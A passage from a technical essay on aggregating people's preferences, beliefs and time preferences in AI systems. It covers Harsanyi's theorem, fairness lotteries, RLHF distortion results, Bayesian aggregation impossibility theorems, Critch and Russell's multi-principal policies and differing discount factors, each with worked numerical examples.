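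| Pareto principle, if there is some pair that everyone ranks the same way | Zero or positive, with at least one positive | Obeying Ann alone |
| Strong Pareto | All positive | Counting Ann 1,000 times as much as Bob |

Even strong Pareto doesn't determine how large the weights are. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so equal weights have no meaning until we choose a common scale. Harsanyi thought that anyone who satisfies the assumptions must act as if they had compared people's utilities, but the theorem doesn't establish which comparisons are correct. It also covers only one preference profile at a time, so the weights could change whenever someone's preferences change. It therefore doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, whose conditions link different profiles.

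Sen raised another objection, that the utilities in the theorem might not measure well-being. They represent a person's choices under risk. If Ann is cautious about risking her well-being, her utility might be the square root of it. Suppose we can give Ann and Bob five units of well-being each, or give one of them ten and the other none. The total well-being is the same, but if both have square-root utilities, the total utility is about 4.5 for the equal division and 3.2 for the unequal one. Adding up these utilities therefore gives priority to people who are worse off, whereas utilitarians traditionally added up well-being itself. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen but argue that the theorem is still important, because it connects our attitude to inequality with each person's attitude to risk.

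### A coin toss or a safe compromise

The theorem excludes some appealing ways to protect the worst-off. Suppose a fair coin gives Ann utility 1 and Bob utility 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. The alternative gives both of them 0.4 for certain. Both prefer the coin, because it gives each an expected utility of 0.5.

| What the rule maximises | Coin | 0.4 each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected minimum | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 each |
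| The minimum expectation | 0.5 | 0.4 | Coin |
| The sum of expected utilities | 1 | 0.8 | Coin |

The first rule ranks the options by how well off the worse-off person ends up. The coin toss always leaves someone with 0, so the rule chooses 0.4 each. This violates the ex ante Pareto principle, since both people would rather toss the coin.

The second rule values an option by the lower of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities before the toss. It respects their shared preference but breaks the *independence axiom*, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. According to this axiom, if one option is better than another, it stays better when we mix both with the same chance of a third option, so a coin toss between two equally good options can't be better than either. But the second rule gives a value of 0 to both "1 for Ann, 0 for Bob" and the reverse, and a value of 0.5 to a coin toss between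 them.

A system that followed the second rule might also change its preference after the coin landed. If it landed heads, the system would then prefer to give both people 0.4, if that were still possible. MaxMin-RLHF also maximises a minimum expectation, but this problem is less serious for a chatbot whose policy doesn't change after training.

### Is a coin toss fairer?

Adding up utilities avoids both problems, but it has a counterintuitive consequence. Diamond's comment *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) describes a government that has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. If giving the good to either person is equally good, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first person. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. Diamond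 and Sen concluded that the independence axiom is unsuitable for collective choices, even if individuals should follow it.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, mention the case of a seaman called Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge at the trial said that the crew should have drawn lots. Two reasons for drawing lots are that they give everyone the same chance and leave less room for prejudice and corruption.

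Harsanyi replied that lotteries have no special moral value. Even if they did, he argued, chance already determines people's talents and circumstances, and it is hard to see why a bureaucrat's lottery would be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Nobody thinks we should redistribute people's genes at random for the sake of fairness.

A related objection is that if a coin toss is fairer than giving the good to Ann, another toss should still be fairer after Ann has won the first. The government would then have to keep tossing and would never hand over the good.

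Epstein and Segal answer that Bob no longer has an equal claim after losing a fair toss. They replace the independence axiom with weaker conditions and prove that collective welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One such function is Ann's expected utility multiplied by Bob's, which is 0.25 for the coin toss, 0.16 for the safe compromise and 0 for giving everything to Ann. This function satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle but still ranks a fair toss above choosing a winner outright.

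To avoid reversing the plan after the toss, the rule has to take the toss into account. Suppose the coin lands heads and the system considers switching to 0.4 each. It should evaluate the whole plan by what Ann and Bob could expect before the toss. A plan to switch after heads but not after tails would have given Ann an expected 0.2 and Bob 0.7, for a product of 0.14. Keeping to the original plan gives 0.25, so the system lets Ann have her prize.

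This is a good answer to the worry about endless tosses, but it makes the right choice depend on what might have happened in the past, which defenders of expected utility theory find hard to accept. We could instead keep Harsanyi's theorem and count unfair treatment as part of the outcome. Adding up utilities then also favours the coin, but only if Bob actually minds being passed over more than he minds losing a fair toss.

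### Must an AI system add up utilities?

The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build an AI system that does what humanity would collectively want if people knew more and had thought longer. The post assumes that people and the AI system maximise expected utility, that the system follows any preference everyone shares, and that everyone shares at least one preference. It concludes that the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because otherwise it would sometimes choose something worse for everyone.

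The post doesn't need to assume Pareto indifference, because it follows from these assumptions. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Everyone then prefers a 1% chance of C and a 99% chance of A to a 1% chance of D and a 99% chance of B, so the system must prefer it too. The same is true if we replace 1% with any smaller chance. But if the system preferred B to A, that preference would outweigh a small enough chance of getting C instead of D, so it can't prefer B. By the same argument, it can't prefer A, so it must be indifferent.

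The argument is valid, but commenters on the post questioned its assumptions. Real people don't maximise expected utility. The theorem also assumes a fixed group of people with fixed preferences, whereas a powerful AI system could create people or change what they want. The post recommends using the preferences of a fixed group, such as everyone alive now, but this leaves out what later generations will want.

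Another objection compares the result with what would happen without the AI system. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. If they fought, each would have a 30% chance of success. A system with unequal weights would give one of them everything, leaving the other worse off than if they had fought. Only a lottery that gives each agent at least a 30% chance leaves neither worse off, and a system that maximises a weighted sum never strictly prefers such a lottery. But another commenter replied that we shouldn't always protect people from becoming worse off. For example, freeing an enslaved person may leave the enslaver worse off.

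The assumption that the AI system maximises expected utility matters most. Epstein and Segal's product rule isn't a weighted sum, yet it never goes against a preference everyone shares. The post's claim that any rule other than a weighted sum will eventually harm everyone is therefore wrong, unless we add that the rule must satisfy the independence axiom.

Changing the weights from one decision to the next can still leave everyone worse off. Suppose a system first chooses between giving Ann 1 unit of utility and giving Bob 2, and later chooses between giving Bob 1 and giving Ann 2. If it counts Ann three times as much as Bob in the first choice, and Bob three times as much as Ann in the second, each gets 1. The opposite choices would have given them 2 each. A system can avoid this by planning both choices together, and it can take fairness into account when it sets the weights for the whole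 plan.

### Can a developer learn the sum from comparisons?

Even if adding up utilities is the right goal, a developer who trains a chatbot on comparisons doesn't observe anyone's utility. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study a population with several types of user. Each type has its own reward for every answer and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model.

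Such choices reveal differences between rewards but not their absolute levels. If we add 10 to all of Bob's rewards, his choices stay the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine the types' rewards for an answer without depending on these arbitrary constants. They conclude that this rules out maximising the minimum reward, which is MaxMin-RLHF's approach. But a developer could avoid this problem by measuring each group's reward relative to its reward under the original model, because the constants then cancel out.

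The average reward is meaningful here only because the Bradley–Terry model provides a way to compare how strongly different people care. That comparison depends on the questionable assumption that people who choose more consistently care more.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that a developer can't learn which answer has the highest average reward from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many there are. Suppose a quarter of users pick answer A over answer B 95% of the time, and the rest pick A 35% of the time. Overall, A wins half of the comparisons. The first group's reward for A is 2.94 higher than for B, and the second group's is 0.62 lower, so A is better by about 0.27 on average. If we swap A and B, B becomes better by the same amount, but each answer still wins half the time. A developer who gets only one comparison from each anonymous user therefore can't tell these two populations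 apart.

Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps. If each user compared A and B three times, with independent errors, 24.7% would pick A every time in the first population and 20.6% in the second. With two comparisons per person, the two populations in this example would still produce identical data. More generally, though, Shirali and colleagues show that two comparisons per person can provide an approximate correction.

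If every type of user compares every pair of responses, a developer can learn the policy with the highest average reward. However, Shirali and colleagues prove that if the developer trains the chatbot directly on these comparisons, without reward models, any method guaranteed to find this policy can use only the comparisons on which all types agree. The developer could instead fit a separate reward model for each type, which uses more of the data but takes more resources.

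Without this information, training follows the Borda count, which can rank responses differently from the average reward. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths.

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The Borda count ranks medium summaries first, although short and long ones have higher average rewards. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". But medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons, and two-thirds of users prefer them to short ones. Many people would think a medium summary is the best choice, and a rule that protects the worst-off would also choose it. The example shows that training doesn't maximise average reward, but not that average reward is the better goal.

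A ranking that depends on which answers happen to be in the data is harder to defend. In another of their examples, increasing one answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of two other answers, even with unlimited data.

### How much welfare can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves the worst-case ratios given earlier for maximal lotteries and the Borda count. Utilities again run from 0 to 1, and η measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

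With one comparison per person and many possible answers, the exact lower bound on the distortion that any method can guarantee is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This is about 1.08 for η = 1, 2.5 for η = 5 and 5 for η = 10.

The proof relies on a case where one good answer can't be distinguished from many worse ones. With η = 5, suppose 20% of users value answer S at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value S at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group almost always picks S and the second only slightly favours the alternatives, so S wins about half of its comparisons. A small adjustment to the group sizes makes it exactly half. Comparisons between the other answers are also 50–50, so the data can't be used to identify S. Yet the average utility of S is 0.2, about two and a half times the 0.08 of each other answer.

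Nash learning from human feedback matches this bound regardless of how the developer samples the comparisons. It still does so when the developer limits how far the chatbot may move from the original model, though Gölz and colleagues then compare it with the best policy within that limit. Ordinary RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at most about η²/4 when η is large and there is no such limit, but it can grow exponentially in η when there is one.

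We can see how by putting numbers into their construction. Let η = 10 and suppose there are three answers.

| Users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose almost every comparison in the data is between C and either A or B. Nearly everyone prefers C, so A and B almost always lose. But B loses slightly less often, because the few users who like it almost always pick it over C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A. This would be harmless if the chatbot could give C, which has the highest reward. But if the original model almost never gives C, and the developer limits how far training can change the model, training can in effect only steer it toward A or B. The higher reward steers it toward B, which has an average utility of 0.0002, about 500 times lower than A's 0.1.

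This requires a large mismatch between the answers in the data and the ones the chatbot can give. Developers often collect comparisons of their own model's answers, which reduces the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of answers match exactly, although its distortion can still reach about η. They also point out that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, fits the same kind of reward to comparisons between models. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked model.

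## What happens when people hold different beliefs?

People who want the same thing can still disagree about how to get it. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of peace and prosperity, which everyone wants but few people would pursue in the same way. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover such disagreements because it assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible results of a decision.

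Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a project that will end in favour of one of them. The winner gets a utility of 1 and the loser gets 0, and each is 90% sure of winning. Without the project, each gets 0.6. Both want the project, since each expects 0.9 from it. But an AI system that adds up their utilities with equal weights will reject it, whatever the system believes about who will win, because the total is always 1 with the project and 1.2 without it. The system therefore violates the ex ante Pareto principle.

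Unequal weights can lead the system to choose the project, but it may then reject other options that both people want. Suppose the system adopts Ann's beliefs and gives her 90% of the weight. The project now scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which beats 0.6. Then Bob asks for a side bet in which he gains 0.1 if he wins the project and loses 0.3 if Ann does, and Ann gets 0.001 for allowing it. Bob expects to gain 0.06, so both of them want the bet. Using Ann's beliefs, the system calculates that Bob would lose 0.26 on average. The bet would therefore lower the weighted total by about 0.025, so the system rejects it.

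### The impossibility theorems

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values, and maximises expected utility. If the group adopts any belief that all its members share, and its decisions are always Pareto-efficient, it must take its beliefs from a single member.

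Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, obtained a similar result for a single preference profile. The problem therefore remains even if we know exactly what everyone wants and believes, and design a collective ranking for that group alone. The version for two people, which Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, proves, is the easiest to state. It has five assumptions:

- Ann and Bob each rank options by expected utility, and the value of a result doesn't depend on which state of the world produced it.
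- The collective ranking has the same form, with one set of probabilities and one utility function.
- Ann's and Bob's probabilities differ.
- Neither person's utility function is a rescaled copy of the other's, or of the other's turned upside down.
- If both people prefer one option to another, so does the collective ranking.

The collective ranking must then be identical to Ann's or Bob's. If we strengthen the last assumption to strong Pareto, no collective ranking is possible. Copying Ann's ranking would fail because Bob's preferences would not count when she is indifferent.

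The proof starts as Harsanyi's does. The Pareto principle makes the collective expected utility a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, with weights a and b. Set everyone's utility for the status quo to zero, and consider an option that produces result x in state s and the status quo in every other state. Its expected utility is the probability of s times the utility of x, so

$$p(s)\,u(x) = a\,p_A(s)\,u_A(x) + b\,p_B(s)\,u_B(x).$$

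If x is certain, the probabilities drop out and u(x) = a u_A(x) + b u_B(x). Multiplying this by p(s) and subtracting the first equation gives

$$a\,[p(s)-p_A(s)]\,u_A(x) + b\,[p(s)-p_B(s)]\,u_B(x) = 0.$$

Some results matter only to Ann. In the project example, one is a lottery with known odds in which Bob wins 60% of the time. Bob values it at 0.6 on the original scale, the same as the status quo, while Ann values it at only 0.4. Bob's term is then zero, so either Ann's weight is zero or the collective probability of s equals hers. This holds for every state, and the same argument applies to Bob with a lottery that matters only to him. The collective probabilities can't match both people's, so one of them has zero weight.

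The same argument works for larger groups if, for every person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. The collective ranking can then give weight only to people whose beliefs are identical to its own. If instead no one's beliefs are a combination of other people's, the collective ranking must have the same utility function as one person, and when both conditions hold, that person is a dictator.

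These conditions are demanding in a large group. For instance, the condition on utilities requires more possible results than people. Mongin notes that without these conditions, other rules may exist. Suppose Cara and Dan join Ann and Bob. Cara wants Ann to win but agrees with Bob about the odds, and Dan wants Bob to win but agrees with Ann. If we add up all four people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own beliefs, we get the same ranking as a system that uses the average belief of 50% and counts everyone equally. Such a system satisfies even strong Pareto and has no dictator. It can reject the project because Cara and Dan each expect only 0.1 from it, so the four don't agree.

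More generally, the impossibility disappears if what people believe is unrelated to what they want. This is probably rare, since people often believe what suits them.

Giving up expected utility doesn't help much. In *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, Zuber (2015) considers a wide class of preferences, including many other models of choice under uncertainty, and finds that the impossibility remains unless everyone maximises expected utility with the same beliefs.

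### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

Ann and Bob agree on the project only because they disagree about who will win. The Pareto principle seems hard to reject when people agree, but *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that this kind of agreement, which it calls *spurious unanimity*, should carry no weight.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a richer, Westernised neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat this as a reason to pay for it, because a preference isn't a reason by itself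 and the reasons behind these preferences contradict each other. The bridge could still be a good idea, but the agreement doesn't settle whether it is.

Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two men who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each must be more than 83% sure of winning to agree. At least one of them is badly overconfident. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though they don't argue that it should be stopped.

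Mongin's argument is about what a third party should prefer on other people's behalf. One objection to it is that we often let people act on contradictory beliefs. For example, someone who sells a share may expect its price to fall while the buyer expects it to rise, and few people think a regulator should step in. But a person can be free to make a bet without anyone else having a reason to want it to happen.

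In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin adds that people may have the final say about their own values, but not about facts, which are open to evidence. Mongin admits that values and facts are hard to separate. People think a hole in the ozone layer is bad, for example, because of what they believe about its effects.

### Respecting agreement only when beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues propose a weaker condition. They call an option a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its results. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the two must tie in the collective ranking. The condition doesn't apply to Ann and Bob's project, because they disagree about the odds.

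This condition is enough to prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem. Gilboa and colleagues show that the condition holds if and only if the collective utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions and the collective probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities. They assume that events can be divided into less and less likely parts, which ensures that there are enough lotteries.

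Surprisingly, the condition constrains collective beliefs even though it applies only where people already agree. Suppose everyone thinks an event has a 50% chance. One option gives X if the event happens and Y if it doesn't, and another option does the reverse. Everyone is indifferent between the two options, so the collective ranking must place them equally. If it ranks X and Y differently, the collective probability of the event must also be 50%. Gilboa and colleagues then use a geometric argument to extend this to events that people disagree about.

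The weights on beliefs don't have to match the weights on utilities. A system could give a doctor's beliefs about a drug more weight than a patient's while counting their interests equally. The weights can be negative or zero unless we add conditions. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) adds axioms that lead to a single rule. The rule takes the plain average of people's beliefs, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds up the rescaled utilities.

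A drawback of averaging beliefs, though, is that the result can depend on whether the averaging happens before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that a drug works, Bob thinks there is a 10% chance, and the system takes the average, 50%. A trial then gives a result that is nine times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. If the system updates its 50% belief, it reaches 90%. But if Ann and Bob update first, they reach about 99% and 50%, and their average is about 74%. A geometric average of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, gives 90% in either order.

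A more serious problem arises when people know different things. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in slides for *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, imagine three possible states of the world, r, s and t. Ann and Bob both start by giving r and t a 49% chance each and s a 2% chance. Ann then learns privately that t is false, and Bob learns privately that r is false.

| | r | s | t |
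|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's belief | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Bob's belief | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Value of option 1 to each | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Value of option 2 to each | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Both people expect 96 from option 1 and 4 from option 2. They have the same values and agree on the probability of every result, so this isn't spurious unanimity in Mongin's sense. An average of their beliefs also favours option 1. But together they know enough to conclude that s is the true state, so option 2 is the right choice. An AI system that talks to both of them should choose option 2 even though they both prefer option 1, or better, tell them that s is the true state.

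### Separating values from beliefs

How to combine people's interests is an ethical question, while how to form accurate beliefs is a question about evidence. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) argue that one theorem shouldn't be used to answer both.

Pivato and Tchouante use the fact that people with very different beliefs can still nearly agree about some events. Ann and Bob may disagree about how warm it will be tomorrow, but neither has much reason to think that the tenth decimal place of the temperature is more likely to be even than odd. The further along the decimal places we go, the closer their probabilities become. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to options that depend on events like these, in the limit where the disagreement vanishes. If everyone prefers one such option to another, the collective ranking must not place the other higher.

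They prove that, under mild conditions, this holds if and only if the collective utility function is a weighted sum of people's utilities, with no negative weights, though some can be zero. The theorem does not restrict the collective beliefs, so an AI system could add up people's utilities and take its probabilities from the best available evidence.

A separate theorem deals with beliefs. It considers options that can lead only to two results, which everyone ranks the same way. If everyone prefers one such option, everyone must think it is more likely to produce the better result. The theorem's condition is that the collective ranking always respects these shared preferences. If it does, and everyone maximises expected utility, the ranking's probabilities must be a weighted average of people's probabilities. But the condition would also favour option 1 in the three-state example, so a developer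 whose system can combine everyone's information has good reason to reject it while accepting the theorem about utilities.

This does avoid the impossibility, but the system no longer satisfies the full ex ante Pareto principle and may still refuse Ann and Bob's project.

### Vague beliefs

Perhaps the impossibility arises because we assume people have exact probabilities. Ann might think only that her chance of winning is between 50% and 90%. In a common model of such beliefs, she judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every probability in her range. Otherwise she may make no judgement.

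This helps if people's ranges overlap. Suppose Bob thinks Ann's chance is between 30% and 70%. A system can then use 60%, which both consider plausible, and add up their utilities. Whenever both people judge one option at least as good as another, they do so for every probability in their ranges, including 60%, so the system also ranks it at least as high. A 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues shows that if people's utilities are diverse enough and no belief is plausible to everyone, the collective ranking has to ignore someone's preferences.

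*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* shows that this escape is fragile. It lets plausibility come in degrees by giving each belief a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible beliefs and higher for less plausible ones. A higher penalty makes it harder for a belief to block a judgement. The paper proves that the collective ranking can give weight to everyone only if at least one belief is most plausible to everyone. If Ann's best guess is 60% and Bob's is 61%, the collective ranking must ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's guess almost as plausible as their own.

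The result is this strict partly because it also requires the collective ranking to have a belief with no penalty. Without that requirement, the ranking could place an option at least as high as another that is slightly better in every possible state. That would be a defect, but a small defect of this kind might be easier to accept than ignoring Bob.

Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (December 2025) examines collective rankings that also respect people's doubts. Under their principle, if nobody judges X to be at least as good as Y, the collective ranking shouldn't place X at least as high as Y. Suppose a reform would give Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in another. The status quo gives each of them 0. Both think the chance of the first state is between 20% and 80%.

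Ann would gain from the reform if that chance were above 70%, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob can't say so either, because he would gain if the chance were below 30%. The principle therefore rules out a collective ranking that places the status quo at least as high as the reform, even though the reform's total is −40 in both states. Ann and Bob have the same range of beliefs, but their agreement is still spurious because they rely on opposite ends of it.

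Kurata and Nakamura prove that, with diverse utilities, the principle implies that either one person's utility function decides everything or the collective ranking gives weight only to people who share one exact probability for each state. They avoid both by applying the principle only to results that everyone ranks the same way. The restricted principle limits how the collective ranking may combine beliefs. Whichever plausible belief we pick from each person, the collective range must contain some weighted average of those beliefs. For example, if Ann thinks the chance of an event is between 60% and 80% and Bob thinks it is between 20% and 30%, the collective range can't consist of 80% alone, because no average of 60% and 30% is that high.

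### Efficient policies that work like bets

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep the full ex ante Pareto principle but give up the single set of beliefs. They study a system that acts over a series of steps for several people, called its principals. Each principal has their own utility function and beliefs about how the world works and what the system will observe. A policy specifies what the system does after every possible history, and Critch and Russell judge a policy's efficiency by the utility each principal expects from it under their own beliefs.

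In their example, a robot divides a cake between two people, Ann and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ann is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both people prefer this second policy, which is a bet on the colour.

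A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities after seeing the cake can't follow this policy. Let r be Ann's weight and 1 − r be Bob's. Whatever the cake's colour, giving Ann the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r).

| Ann's weight | What the robot does | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
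| Exactly 1/3 | Splits it or gives it all to Bob | At most 20 | At least 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits it or gives it all to Ann | At least 20 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Ann the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

Even if the robot used the colour to break a tie, one person would still expect no more than 20, and no fixed weight gives both people 27.

Critch and Russell's main theorem describes what an efficient policy does instead. For some starting weights w, the system chooses each action to maximise

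$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[U_A] + w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[U_B].$$

P_A(o) is the probability Ann initially assigned to everything the system has observed so far, given its actions. E_A[U_A] is Ann's expected utility under her own beliefs, updated on those observations. Each person's weight therefore grows relative to the other's if their beliefs predicted the observations better, and shrinks if they predicted them worse.

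Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Ann the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives it all to Ann. If each had been only 60% sure of the colour, the scores would be 18, 20 and 12, and the robot would split the cake. Because half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one, the robot gives one person the whole cake only when the disagreement is large enough.

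Every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, because the system can choose between policies at random, which makes the set of achievable pairs of expected utilities convex. Critch and Russell then treat the weights as the probabilities of a coin toss that determines whether the system is in the world as Ann describes it, with her utility function, or in the world as Bob describes it, with his. Maximising the weighted sum is the same as doing as well as possible without knowing how the coin landed. As the system makes observations, Bayes' rule changes the probability that it is in Ann's world, which is why the weights shift. If Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, the observations are equally likely in both worlds, so the weights stay fixed and we get Harsanyi's weighted sum.

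This is consistent with Mongin's theorem, which assumes that a result has the same value in every state. In the version with the coin, a result's value depends on whose world is real. Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if we drop this assumption completely, but the collective ranking then no longer determines a unique set of probabilities.

The policy can be harsh on the person who predicts worse. Suppose the system makes ten independent observations, and Ann had given each a 60% chance while Bob had given each a 40% chance. If they started with equal weights, Ann's weight is now about 58 times Bob's. Bob accepted this policy because he expected to predict better than Ann. But the new weights apply to all later decisions, including ones unrelated to the predictions. Being worse at forecasting doesn't make Bob's interests less important, and under the approach of Gilboa and colleagues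 it need not reduce his weight.

### Should an AI system settle bets it knows someone will lose?

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In their model, the system has no beliefs of its own, but an actual AI system may know more than the people it serves. Suppose the robot has already seen that the cake is red when Ann and Bob choose its policy. Bob still expects 27 from the bet, but the robot knows that he will get nothing.

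If the robot tells Ann and Bob what it knows, Bob will refuse the bet, and they can agree to split the cake. If it says nothing, it helps Ann and harms Bob. The policy is efficient only relative to beliefs that the robot could easily have corrected, so its efficiency is a weak reason to stay silent. Critch and Russell suggest further work on helping principals share information, perhaps in exchange for changes to the weights.

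The case is harder when the system explains its view and nobody believes it. Suppose it thinks that Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of winning the project. It then expects each of them to get 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 they already have. It must either go ahead, expecting to make both of them worse off, or overrule two people who have heard its reasons and still agree on what they want.

One useful test is whether everyone would gain under some single belief. Brandl applies it to a similar example. The project fails the test because Ann gains only if her chance of winning is above 60% and Bob gains only if it is below 40%. The cake bet also fails, but so does every bet in which one person's gain is another's loss. That includes Critch and Russell's example of a friendly \$100 bet on the year Michael Jackson was born, and it would be absurd for an AI system to refuse to hold the money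 for that. The test is therefore more useful for finding decisions that need a closer look than for deciding what to forbid.

The decision to accept such a bet should depend heavily on the stakes. Critch and Russell want to make it more attractive for rival nations to share one powerful AI system than to race to build their own. A policy that rewards whoever predicts better could help, since each nation may expect to benefit. But the bet is also most dangerous in this case, because a nation that loses nearly all its influence has a strong reason to break the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the parties still uphold it after the bets are settled. The losing nation's citizens would also bear the loss, although many never shared their government's confidence. Guaranteeing each nation a minimum weight would limit the damage, but would make the policy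 somewhat less efficient by the nations' own beliefs.

For an ordinary chatbot, the more practical problem is to separate what people believe from what they value. An annotator may prefer an answer that recommends a vitamin supplement only because they think the supplement prevents colds. A reward model trained on such comparisons learns a mixture of beliefs and values, so a chatbot trained to score well on it may repeat the annotators' mistakes even if it has better information. A developer could instead ask people to compare results, such as fewer colds or more money saved, and use the system's own knowledge to predict which advice leads to which result.

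## What happens when people discount the future differently?

People who agree about the facts can still disagree about how long to wait. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting rewards, a number called the discount factor expresses patience. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward loses 10% of its value for each step of delay. A series of rewards is worth

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

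where γ is the discount factor.

The discount factor can have other meanings too. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that γ can be the probability that a task continues for another step. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that discounting also makes learning more stable, because distant rewards add noise. Developers can therefore have good reasons, unrelated to anyone's patience, for choosing a discount factor. The theorems below concern discount factors that represent what people want.

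### An agent that never starts work

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. We can think of play as what Ann wants and work as what Bob wants.

| Plan | Ann (play) | Bob (work) | Total |
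|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play on the first day and work from then on. But if the agent recalculates on the second day, it gets the same table and plays again. It plays forever, always planning to start work the next day, and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

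This agent lacks *dynamic consistency*, which requires that the best plan today still be the best plan tomorrow. The inconsistency comes from combining two discount factors with *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the present state and action. The agent can't take into account that it has already played, so it evaluates its options each day as if it were the first day.

Giving Ann and Bob the same discount factor would make the agent consistent, but it wouldn't help Bob. A day of play is worth more than a day of work, so the agent would now plan to play forever.

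### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis proves that an agent whose ranking of plans depends only on the present state can't meet all of these conditions if people's discount factors may differ:

- Each person ranks plans by expected utility, and so does the agent.
- The agent is dynamically consistent.
- If everyone is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent (Pareto indifference).
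- The agent is sensitive to each person's preferences, so it ignores nobody.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, say aU<sub>A</sub> + bU<sub>B</sub> for Ann and Bob. Sensitivity means that neither weight is zero. Now compare two plans that start with the same step and differ only afterwards. Ann discounts everything after that step by γ<sub>A</sub> and Bob discounts it by γ<sub>B</sub>, so today the agent ranks the remaining steps by

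$$a\gamma_A U_A + b\gamma_B U_B.$$

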